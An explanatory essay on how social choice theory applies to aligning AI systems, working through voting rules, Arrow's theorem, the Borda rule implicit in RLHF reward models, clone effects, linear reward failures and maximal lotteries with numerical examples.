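# Voting on an AI System's Values: Aggregation Rules, Strategic Voting and the Number of Viable Options

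## What is voted on, by whom and with what ballots

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its founding dispute, between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet in eighteenth-century France, was about how to count ballots, and elections have remained its main subject. Researchers have recently applied it to artificial intelligence. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train each model towards some behaviours and away from others. This is known as alignment, and people disagree about which behaviours are right. Some want a chatbot to answer a medical question outright, while others want it to send the user to a doctor. If one model serves them all, its developer ends up following some rule for settling the disagreement, even if nobody has written it down.

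The standard training method treats disagreement as the result of mistakes, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If people disagree only because some of them are mistaken, there is nothing to settle, and the developer should estimate the right answer, much as a scientist averages noisy measurements. This is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for whether a model should write a satire of a religious figure, where asking more people only measures the split more precisely. Another way to avoid settling a disagreement is to build a separate model for each group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this to a party of friends splitting up between two restaurants, but they note that a national government may need a single system for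 all its citizens and that several systems with different goals may come into conflict.

### Where developers combine people's input

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of shaping a language model after its first training on internet text. The developer collects prompts, has the model write two or more responses to each, and asks a rater which response is better. The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one response to the other. In the usual version, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a rater prefers y to z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). Finally the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The raters' views merge at the fitting step. Suppose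 60 of 100 raters prefer y to z, and these are the only two responses. The best-fitting gap is then ln(60/40), about 0.41, and it would be exactly the same if all 100 raters were torn and each chose y six times in ten. The rest of the training uses only the gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the consequence for a pool of unrepresentative contractors: the model ends up optimising an implicit aggregation rule and not the preferences of society. (Under ideal conditions, as Halpern and colleagues show, that rule ranks responses as Borda's would.)

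Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, involves people earlier, when they write a list of principles. The model drafts a response and is asked several times to revise it in line with a principle drawn from the list, and the developer trains the model on the last revision. A second model then reads a prompt, some of the principles and two responses, and the probability it gives to each response goes into the data for a reward model in place of a human comparison. People's views are combined before training starts, when somebody decides what goes on the list. Bai and colleagues chose the principles for research purposes and "in a fairly ad-hoc way", a description of theirs that Conitzer and colleagues quote. Some of the combining also happens later, because a principle of candour and a principle of kindness can favour different responses, and the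 second model's reading of the list then decides between them.

### Options and ballots

The voters may be paid raters, an invited panel, the users of a platform or, in principle, a whole public. The options they vote on, also called alternatives, range from single responses to whole constitutions. In RLHF, the options are usually two responses to one prompt. A rater can compare them in a minute, but the reward model has to generalize from that comparison to other responses, prompts and people. A vote on a principle applies to more cases, but twenty candidate principles, each in or out, make more than a million possible lists. Voting on principles one at a time works well if no voter's opinion of one principle depends on which others pass, a condition known as separability. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives a reason to doubt that this condition holds for helpfulness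 and harmlessness, since a very helpful response may unavoidably carry some risk. Voting on whole constitutions avoids this problem because voters judge each set of principles together, but they can choose only among the constitutions that someone has drafted.

People could also vote on the trained model itself. Training selects its parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, but Conitzer and colleagues regard the set of all parameter settings as hopeless for voters to think about. A computer can still compare settings on people's behalf. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats a simplified case in which each person values an output by a weighted sum of its features, and shows that maximising total welfare is then a linear optimisation problem over a flat-sided region, the "impact space". The options could also be policies,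 meaning the probabilities with which a model gives its various responses to each prompt. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) points out that economists have mostly studied full rankings and political scientists single winners, whereas a language model produces a distribution over responses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a distribution may also be fairer on a controversial question, because any one fixed answer leaves out something that matters to one side.

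The form of the ballot limits what any rule can do with it.

| Ballot | What the voter does | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vote | Names one option | The favourite | All opinion about the other options |
| Ranking | Orders the options | Every preference between two options | How strong those preferences are |
| Approval | Marks all acceptable options | Where the voter draws the line | The order on either side of the line |
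| Rating | Grades each option, say from 0 to 10 | Rough strength of preference | Whether one voter's 7 means the same as another's |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two | One preference | Opinion about options not on show |

Ratings carry the most information, but the winner can depend on how they are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. The first candidate has the highest mean (2.6), the second has the highest median (3), and three of the five voters grade the third above both of the others. Richer ballots also take more effort to fill in, and a developer has to be able to use them. Conitzer and colleagues say feedback should be natural to give, informative about the person's values and usable in training. In 2024, an open comment box met the first two requirements but not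 the third, although they thought a language model might translate comments into formal preferences.

### Four counts of the same 23 ballots

Suppose 23 citizens must choose one of three draft constitutions, A, B and C, for an AI system, and each citizen ranks all three. The numbers come from an example by Conitzer and colleagues.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
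| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A profile is the full set of ballots, and a voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns an outcome. Plurality, the rule used in most British and American elections, counts only first places. B has nine first places, A has eight and C has six, so plurality elects B.

Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority. Here, no option starts with the 12 ballots needed for a majority. C has the fewest, so four of its six ballots go to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11.

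The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, which here means two points for a first place and one for a second. A gets 8 × 2 + 4 = 20 points, B gets 9 × 2 + 6 = 24, and C gets 6 × 2 + 13 = 25. C wins despite having the fewest first places because it has the fewest last places, with four against eight for B and eleven for A.

Ranked pairs begins with the majority vote between each pair of options. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning no option beats every other one head to head. Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A (a margin of seven) and B over C (three), then skips A over B (one). The resulting order is B, C, A, so B wins.

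Each of the three drafts wins under at least one of these rules, even though every citizen's opinion stays the same. A developer who reports only that "the public voted" for a constitution has left out the voting rule, which can decide the result. The ballot format matters as well. If the organisers had collected pairwise comparisons and kept only the totals for the three pairs, they could still work out the Borda and ranked pairs winners, but not the plurality or instant runoff winners. An option's Borda score is the sum of its votes in its pairwise contests (12 + 8 for A, 11 + 13 for B, 10 + 15 for C). But the same totals would also come from 8 voters with the ranking ABC, 5 with BCA, 4 with CAB and 6 with CBA, and in that electorate C wins under both plurality and instant runoff. The same limit applies to standard RLHF data, which consist of pairwise comparisons.

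### Arrow's theorem, and what it leaves open for AI

Earlier writers had studied voting rules one by one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow started instead from properties that a good procedure should have, and asked which procedures have them. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, there are five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included.
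- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the result follows whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter compares x and y in the same way in two profiles, the result compares x and y in the same way in both.

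Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters no procedure meets all five.

Deciding each pair by majority satisfies independence but fails social ordering, as the cycle among the 23 citizens shows. Plurality, instant runoff, Borda and ranked pairs all produce an ordering but violate independence. Suppose every citizen moves draft C to the bottom of the ballot while keeping A and B in the same order. Plurality, Borda and ranked pairs then switch from placing B above A to placing A above B (by 35 points to 34 under Borda). Instant runoff places A above B both times, but its order of A and C depends on B. It originally placed A above C, but if every citizen moves B to the bottom instead, C leads A by 15 first places to 8. Plurality can also violate weak Pareto, since two drafts that nobody ranks first tie at zero even if everybody prefers one to the other.

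Giving up the ordering instead does not look promising. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, show that dropping only transitivity (the requirement that if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z) while keeping the other conditions produces a cycle through all the options, which gives no information about which is best. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to weaken independence. Borda satisfies one weaker version, in which the comparison of x and y may also depend on how many options each voter places between them.

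How much this matters in practice is an empirical question, and a condition that a rule fails after a single violation is a poor way to measure it. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) remove each candidate in turn, recount, and measure how far the order of the others changes. Their score is 1 if nothing moves and 0 if every removal reverses the order completely. On the 23 ballots, instant runoff and ranked pairs score 2/3, while plurality and Borda score only 1/3. In 1,070 Scottish local elections, however, Borda consistently scored highest of the five rules they compared, which did not include ranked pairs. The 23 ballots were chosen to make rules disagree, so they don't show how often rules will disagree about real constitutions, and the Scottish elections don't settle that either.

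Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, with raters as the voters and model outputs as the options. He concluded that no unique voting rule can align an AI system through RLHF while respecting democratic norms, by which he means treating all raters equally. He also applied Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can, for every possible set of preferences, both respect unanimous preferences and let two or more people each decide a private matter of their own, such as the colour of their walls. From this he inferred that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, and he advised developers to build models for particular groups of users and to publish their voting rules.

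The argument from Arrow is overstated. All four counts above treat citizens equally, in that the result stays the same if two people swap ballots. They lack independence, but democracy does not obviously require it. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Reddy reads Mishra as denying that an AI system can be aligned with society as a whole, and quotes an earlier reply by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, who accept Arrow's constraints but see no need to "give up on social alignment entirely". The argument from Sen is also weaker than it sounds. His theorem shows that the two demands conflict in some profiles, which does not establish Mishra's further claim that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. A developer can let users settle private matters for themselves and accept that there will sometimes be another outcome that everyone would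 have preferred.

Arrow's result also depends on what voters submit and what the procedure returns. Asking voters for more than a ranking helps. Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought that comparing the strength of different people's preferences made no sense, so graded ballots fall outside his framework. John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem does too. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researchers usually base the case for aggregation on this theorem, which makes the system's utility function a weighted sum of individual utilities but does not supply the weights. Returning a winner instead of a ranking does not avoid Arrow's problem, because a similar theorem covers that case. A procedure may also return probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes such a rule and finds that RLHF itself violates independence.

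Sometimes the voters' opinions are simply less varied than Arrow required a procedure to handle. If every citizen placed the drafts on one scale from permissive to cautious and preferred those nearer to their own position, majority cycles could not arise. The 23 citizens do not fit such a scale, because each draft comes last on somebody's ballot and the middle one never would. Whether real disagreements about AI behaviour fit one is a question about people, and Arrow's theorem has no bearing on it. (He also took ballots to be honest; Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite later proved a separate theorem about voters who misreport.)

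Mishra's request that developers publish their voting rules is justified even without the impossibility claim, because the same ballots can elect any of three drafts depending on the rule. When he wrote, companies such as OpenAI did not report a voting rule in the documents that accompany their models, so outsiders had to work out from the training method how raters' disagreements had been settled.

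## The voting rule inside pooled human feedback

Outsiders can work out the exact rule for reward learning, at least under ideal conditions, because fitting a reward model is a mathematical problem with a known solution. Suppose the 23 citizens act as raters, each comparing every pair of drafts, and the developer fits a score r to each draft. The Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Every comparison in which a rater chose y over z adds −ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) to a total called the loss, and the developer looks for the scores that minimize it. If two drafts have equal scores, each comparison between them adds 0.69. If one scores 2 points higher, a comparison adds 0.13 when the rater chose that draft and 2.13 when the rater chose the other.

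### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Let n(y, z) be the number of citizens who prefer y to z. As r(y) increases, the loss from the contest between y and z changes at the rate 23σ(r(y) − r(z)) − n(y, z), which is the number of votes the model predicts for y minus the number y received. At the minimum, these differences add up to zero over all of y's contests, so the predicted total for y equals the actual total, which is y's Borda score (20 for A, 24 for B and 25 for C).

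To show that a higher total means a higher score r, suppose each draft also faces itself and takes half of the 23 votes, which adds 11.5 to every total. The predicted total for y is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of 23σ(t − r(z)) over all the drafts z, including y. The function f is the same for every draft and rises with t, so the draft with more Borda points must have the higher r. Only the gaps between scores matter, so the scores can be chosen to sum to zero. Solving the equations then gives about −0.175 for A, 0.058 for B and 0.117 for C, so reward learning puts C first.

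These scores get two of the three contests wrong. They imply that 51% of citizens prefer C to B, when 13 of the 23 prefer B, and that 56% prefer B to A, when 12 of the 23 prefer A. Some error was unavoidable because the majority preferences form a cycle, which no three scores can reproduce. But scores can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. If three raters rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, a majority prefers x to each of the others, yet y gets the highest reward, with seven Borda points to x's six.

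Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof, trace the equality of predicted and actual totals to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the ranking result for RLHF. The result assumes that the developer knows how the raters split on every pair and can give each response any score. Real training meets neither assumption, because a response may appear in only one comparison and one neural network computes all the scores. Pooled comparisons therefore implement Borda in the ideal case, but a trained reward model may depart from it.

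The theorem also covers comparisons between responses drawn at random from some distribution. A response's Borda score is then the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival, so it depends on which rivals the developer samples as well as on the raters. Responses that most people find acceptable do well, and responses that some love and others hate do badly. Halpern and colleagues mention the old complaint that this gives bland options an advantage. (The Borda winner can also fall well short of the option with the highest total welfare.)

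A small difference in reward can become a large difference in behaviour. In the last stage of RLHF, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the model originally gave responses B and C, which are one Borda point apart, equally often. With β at 10, C becomes 1.8 times as likely as B, and with β at 50 about 18 times as likely.

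### Majority labels give Copeland's rule

Some developers put the same comparison to several raters and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues cite many prominent systems that do this. The derivation above still applies, but B's 13-to-10 win over C now counts as 23 to 0. A draft's total is now 23 times the number of contests it wins, so the rewards rank the drafts by contests won. This is Copeland's rule, which Arthur Copeland described in 1951. Each of the three drafts wins one contest among the 23 citizens, so they all get the same reward.

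If one of the four citizens with the ranking ABC moved B to the top, B would beat both rivals and be the Copeland winner. The loss would have no minimum, because raising B's score would always reduce the loss further. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with such a penalty the scores still rank options by their share of votes won.

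*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to picking Copeland winners. This is right for majority labels, but not if the developer keeps every vote or sends each comparison to one randomly chosen rater. In those cases, the labels reproduce the split among raters on average, so the voting rule is Borda's.

Copeland's rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, while Borda's rule sometimes doesn't. But majority labels discard the margin, so a 12 to 11 split counts for as much as a unanimous vote, and a few unreliable raters can reverse a close result. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent raters in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts.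 The data were ratings of harm, not pairwise comparisons, and the study measured changes in the labels, not in models trained on them. If pairwise majorities are anywhere near as fragile, a ranking that depends only on who won each contest will be fragile too.

### Near-copies can change the winner

Suppose someone adds a fourth draft, B′, which is identical to B except for a few clumsy sentences. Every citizen ranks it just below B, and nobody changes their mind about A, B or C.

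| Draft | Borda points before | Votes won against B′ | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| B | 24 | 23 | 47 |
| C | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| B′ | – | – | 24 |

B now wins easily because it gains 23 extra points for beating an inferior version of itself, while C gains only ten. Instant runoff still elects A, and ranked pairs still elects B. Majority labels would not protect the developer, since C drops out of the three-way tie under Copeland's rule, leaving A and B tied with two wins each.

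Voting theorists call B and B′ clones, meaning options that every voter ranks next to each other. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones. Under a rule that meets this condition, removing one of a set of clones never changes whether an option outside the set wins or whether the winner comes from the set. Borda fails the condition, and anyone who can add options can exploit this without altering a ballot, whereas a voter who wants to sway a Borda count has to misreport their preferences, for instance by ranking a strong rival last.

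Near-identical candidates are rare in elections, where officials control the list, but a language model produces near-identical responses all the time. The developer samples several responses to the same prompt, and most of the model's probability usually lies on a few underlying answers, so the sample contains the same answer in different words, in a different order or at greater length. The number of versions of each answer depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, and has little to do with what raters value. The developer can merge exact duplicates before training, but it is harder to know what to do with paraphrases.

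Everyone considers B′ worse than B, but a copy of equal quality can also distort the result. If the citizens split evenly between B and B′, B gets 35.5 points and C gets 35. The clone doesn't have to resemble the eventual winner either. In the example Procaccia and colleagues use for their proof, three groups of raters make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, and option a beats b by 1.59 to 1.50 in total win rate. Duplicating the third option, c, puts b ahead by 2.14 to 2.04, because b does better against c than a does, and win rates against c now count twice.

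### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

The standard loss does not satisfy a version of clone independence that Procaccia and colleagues propose for reward models. This version requires that, for any tolerance, there is a distance such that adding a new response within that distance of an existing one gives the two nearly the same reward and changes no other reward by more than the tolerance.

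They remedy this by giving near-copies less weight. They treat each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and set its weight to the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. In a unit square, responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42. The developer then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both responses. The fitted rewards rank responses by a weighted win rate, in which beating two near-copies counts for about as much as beating one response.

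On the 23 ballots, let A and C have a weight of one third each and let B and B′ share the last third. If citizens split evenly between B and B′, the correction works, and C's weighted win rate is 0.529 to B's 0.514. (A draft drawn against itself counts as half a win.) But if all 23 citizens prefer B to B′, as in the table, B still wins by 0.598 to 0.529. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that preferences change gradually with distance, so that raters choose between two nearly identical responses almost at random. That assumption fails if, for example, all the raters notice the same misplaced comma. A developer could count every comparison between near-copies as a tie, which makes C the winner again here, but would then have to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

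The method also depends on how the developer measures closeness between responses. In practice, the positions come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have similar embeddings but deserve very different rewards. The boundaries of the space matter too, because a strange response alone in a large empty region gets a large weight even if the model would hardly ever write it. Halpern and colleagues say, in effect, that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must specify when two responses are similar.

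Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on trained reward models. They used one prompt, "Describe Paris", and had GPT-4o mini write the descriptions and simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then trained neural networks on two sets of comparisons, one of which contained extra near-copies. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward when the network was trained on the original data, but descriptions about art had the highest when it was trained on the data with near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages were nearly the same for both datasets. So the problem can also occur outside the idealised model, in which every pair gets many comparisons and each response's score can be set independently. It is unclear how common the problem is, because the raters were simulated and, as Procaccia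 and colleagues note, ordinary answers to this prompt might not fall into such distinct groups.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model that computes every score from one set of parameters can score responses that no rater has seen, but it can lose a guarantee that Borda provides. If every rater prefers x to y, then x gets more Borda points than y, so x also gets a higher reward when each response's score can be set independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that x can fail to get the higher reward when the reward has a restricted form.

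They work in a setting called linear social choice. Each response has a list of numerical features, each rater values a response by a weighted sum of those features, and the reward must also be a weighted sum of them. A developer can build a simple reward model of this kind by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using the remaining network's output as the features, and fitting only the weights.

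Three raters judge responses on two features, detail and warmth. Two of them give both features a weight of 1, and the third gives detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. Each response has a near-copy with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth, which all three raters prefer to the original by 0.01. When the raters compare all six responses, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives a reward with weights of about 0.43 on detail and 0.08 on warmth. Each near-copy then scores 0.0027 lower than its original (−0.0043 for detail and +0.0016 for warmth), so the reward reverses all three unanimous preferences.

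The comparisons that raters dispute cause this. Two raters prefer a to b to c and the third has the opposite order, so the loss is lowest when the reward falls by roughly equal steps from a to b to c. A weight on detail alone produces those steps, so warmth gets almost no weight. The unanimous comparisons involve differences of a few hundredths and barely affect the loss. If scores could be set freely, the developer could move each near-copy above its original, but here that would require changing a weight that also affects every other comparison. The reward also departs from the full ranking that two of the three raters share, although weights of 1 and 1 would reproduce it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the same second failure in the original example by Ge and colleagues.

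Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the situation to spending a limited budget. When raters disagree about a comparison, a large gap in either direction increases the loss, which keeps the weights small. The loss is lowest when the available weight goes to differences that are large or frequent. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that the failure can occur with a single rater if the developer caps the weights directly.

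Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. For a polynomial reward of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and suitable limits on its parameters, there are three raters and a set of responses for which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. However, the responses are chosen to defeat a model that is already fixed, and the number needed grows with the model. For a polynomial of degree d, it is d(d + 1) + 2, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. A network large enough to fit every response in the data separately would be back in the ideal case for those responses, but not for new ones.

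These proofs show that the failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in a trained reward model. The linear setting doesn't cover training the features along with the weights, which developers often do. Large pools of raters will also seldom be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the voters are a handful of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response could then earn a higher reward than one that is better on every principle.

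There are several ways to restore the guarantee. Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule adapted to the linear setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead adds a unanimity constraint, which requires any response that all raters prefer to another to have a higher reward by at least a fixed margin. It also adds a separate correction term to each response's weighted sum. Since those terms are specific to particular responses, it is not obvious that the guarantee carries over to responses outside the data.

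Hollender and Kraiczy change the data instead of the loss. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point in all directions equally often. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Pairs sampled from a single language model are unlikely to have differences like these, for the same reason that they include so many near-copies, so a developer would have to select or reweight the comparisons.

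## Rules that choose one outcome and rules that choose by lottery

A developer who objects to the voting rule implicit in the loss function can hold the vote first and train afterwards. This is straightforward when the vote is on whole constitutions, because the developer can train the model on the text the vote selects. For single responses, Conitzer and colleagues suggest replacing the lone rater with a jury. Each juror ranks several responses to the same prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and only the combined ranking is used to train the reward model. They call this reinforcement learning from collective human feedback.

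Suppose the 23 citizens are the jury and the developer has chosen ranked pairs. The reward model then learns from three comparisons, B over C, B over A and C over A, which don't reflect the 12 citizens' preference for A over B. Fitting scores to these comparisons still amounts to a Borda count, but the Borda count of a single ranking is that same ranking, so under ideal conditions the rewards keep the jury's order. (As with majority labels, the developer needs a penalty on large scores.) This lets the developer choose the rule deliberately and publish it. However, 23 people work on one prompt when they could have covered 23, and the collective ranking doesn't show how close each contest was. A reward model with too few parameters can still reverse parts of the ranking.

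### Four rules that pick a single winner

The same rules can serve a jury that ranks responses and a public that chooses among drafts.

| Rule | Ballot | Procedure | Effect of a near-copy of B on A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | Ranking | Remove the option with the fewest first places, transfer its ballots, repeat | None, because ballots for one copy pass to the other |
| Ranked pairs | Ranking | Accept majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that complete a cycle | None |
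| Approval | A mark for each acceptable option | Most marks wins | None, if voters mark both copies or neither |
| Median grade | A grade for each option | Highest median wins | None, if the other grades stay the same |

All four handle copies of an option better than plurality does. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48% at an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality. Under instant runoff, the votes for one floor would pass to the other.

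The rules differ more in how they treat compromises. Suppose the drafts run from permissive (A) through moderate (B) to cautious (C), and 9 citizens rank them ABC, 3 BAC, 3 BCA and 8 CBA. B beats A by 14 to 9 and C by 15 to 8. But B has the fewest first-place votes, with six, so instant runoff eliminates it and elects A over C by 12 to 11. The usual complaint about instant runoff is that it can eliminate a compromise that would beat every rival head to head.

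An option can also lose under instant runoff because it gained support. A wins in the original profile. If three of the nine citizens with the ranking BCA moved A from last place to first, B and C would tie for last with six first places each. If the tie-break then removed B, all its ballots would go to C, and A would lose to C by 12 to 11.

Ranked pairs is Condorcet-consistent, meaning it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so it picks B from the permissive-to-cautious profile. One objection to Condorcet-consistent rules is that they count a faint preference as much as a strong one, so B would win even if most citizens found it barely tolerable. The other is that when majority preferences form a cycle with no Condorcet winner, each rule needs a further procedure that voters may find hard to follow.

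Approval voting favours compromise drafts if people mark their second choices. In the permissive-to-cautious profile, all 23 citizens mark B if everyone marks two drafts, but only six do if everyone marks one. The main objection to the rule is that the result depends on how many drafts people mark. With the original rankings, B wins if all citizens mark only their favourite, and C wins with 19 marks if all mark their top two. A wins with 12 if the four citizens who rank the drafts CAB mark two and everybody else marks one. All these ballots are honest, since nobody marks a draft while leaving one they prefer unmarked.

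Median grades also tend to favour a draft that most people think decent, because a few very low grades cannot pull a median down. The trouble is that a median discards almost everything else on the ballots. Suppose eleven citizens grade A at 9 and B at 7, eleven grade A at 3 and B at 1, and one grades A at 5 and B at 6. B wins with a median of 6 to A's 5, although 22 of the 23 citizens graded A higher. (The median does have an advantage against exaggerated grades.)

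When the options are drafts, I think the objection to instant runoff is the most serious of these in practice, because a drafting committee is likely to produce a moderate draft that few voters rank first.

### The majority-margin game

Whichever draft wins on the original 23 ballots, some majority prefers another one. A maximal lottery instead gives each draft a probability of being chosen. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn.

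The probabilities come from a game. Two players each choose a draft without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the number of citizens who prefer the first player's draft minus the number who prefer the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount.

| First player's choice | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 3 |
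| C | 7 | −3 | 0 |

Any fixed choice loses to one of the others, so a careful player randomises. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of drafts A, B and C. The expected payoff is −b + 7c against A, a − 3c against B and −7a + 3b against C. In a maximal lottery, none of these is negative. Three times the first payoff plus seven times the second plus the third equals zero, so if none is negative, all three must be zero. Then b = 7c and a = 3c, and since the probabilities sum to one, A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11.

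The lottery's expected margin is (7/11)(−1) + (1/11)(7) = 0 against A, (3/11)(1) + (1/11)(−3) = 0 against B, and (3/11)(−7) + (7/11)(3) = 0 against C. No draft beats the lottery, and no other lottery can either, because the expected margin between the two lotteries would be a weighted average of these three zeros.

Each draft's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B does well because the only draft that beats it, A, loses heavily to C. This rule can perversely lower a draft's chance when a citizen ranks it higher. If one of the four citizens with the ranking ACB switched to CAB, C's lead over A would grow from seven to nine. The probabilities of A, B and C would become 3/13, 9/13 and 1/13, and C's chance would fall from 9.1% to 7.7%.

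When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability, so the moderate draft B would win in the permissive-to-cautious profile. Exact copies cause no trouble. B′, the clumsier version of B that changed the Borda winner, gets a probability of zero and leaves the other three probabilities unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate copies can affect the lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose 12 of 23 citizens prefer response y to response z, so y is certain to win. Then add y′, a light edit of y. Twelve citizens prefer y′ to y, but one of y's supporters ranks y′ below z. Now y beats z, z beats y′ and y′ beats y, each by a single vote, and z's probability rises from zero to one third.

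How often the lottery would need to randomise depends on how often majorities form cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of raters grows. That cannot hold for every set of options, because the chance of a cycle would be only about 9% if a large public ranked three drafts at random. Cycles are more likely among the thousands of responses a model could give, but they need not involve the best ones.

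### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to policies. One policy beats another if a random rater, shown a response from each, is more likely to prefer the first policy's response. The developer looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival. Halpern and colleagues note that this policy is exactly the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

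A developer can find the lottery for three drafts by hand and for a longer list by linear programming, but nobody can list every response a language model might give. Training therefore approaches the solution through self-play. The model's responses compete against those of opponents built from its earlier versions, a preference model predicts which response a rater would choose, and the developer adjusts the model to win more often. A penalty for drifting applies to both players and guarantees a single equilibrium. The preference model compares two responses without having to score each one separately, so it can represent a majority cycle, which a reward model cannot.

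The theory deals with disagreement more than the experiments do. Rémi Munos and colleagues, who introduced the method, tested it on text summarization, where people's values seldom conflict. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a related form of self-play learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model on simulated control tasks. Neither experiment measured whether a public with conflicting values would be happier with the resulting chatbot.

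### Leaving a model's values to chance

Language models already choose their words partly at random, and for many contested questions, giving two users different answers does no harm. Halpern and colleagues add that sampling from several policies keeps a model from repeating a few high-reward responses. Conitzer and colleagues offer a non-random alternative, in which a rule selects perhaps three responses and the model lists them together as typical answers.

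A constitution also decides what a model refuses to do, and choosing the draft by lottery in every conversation works badly for refusals. If the permissive draft A governed 3/11 of conversations, a user who wanted something only A allows could keep trying. The probability that at least one of five attempts would succeed is 1 − (8/11)^5, or about 80%. Draft A would in effect govern persistent users, who may be the people the cautious citizens were worried about.

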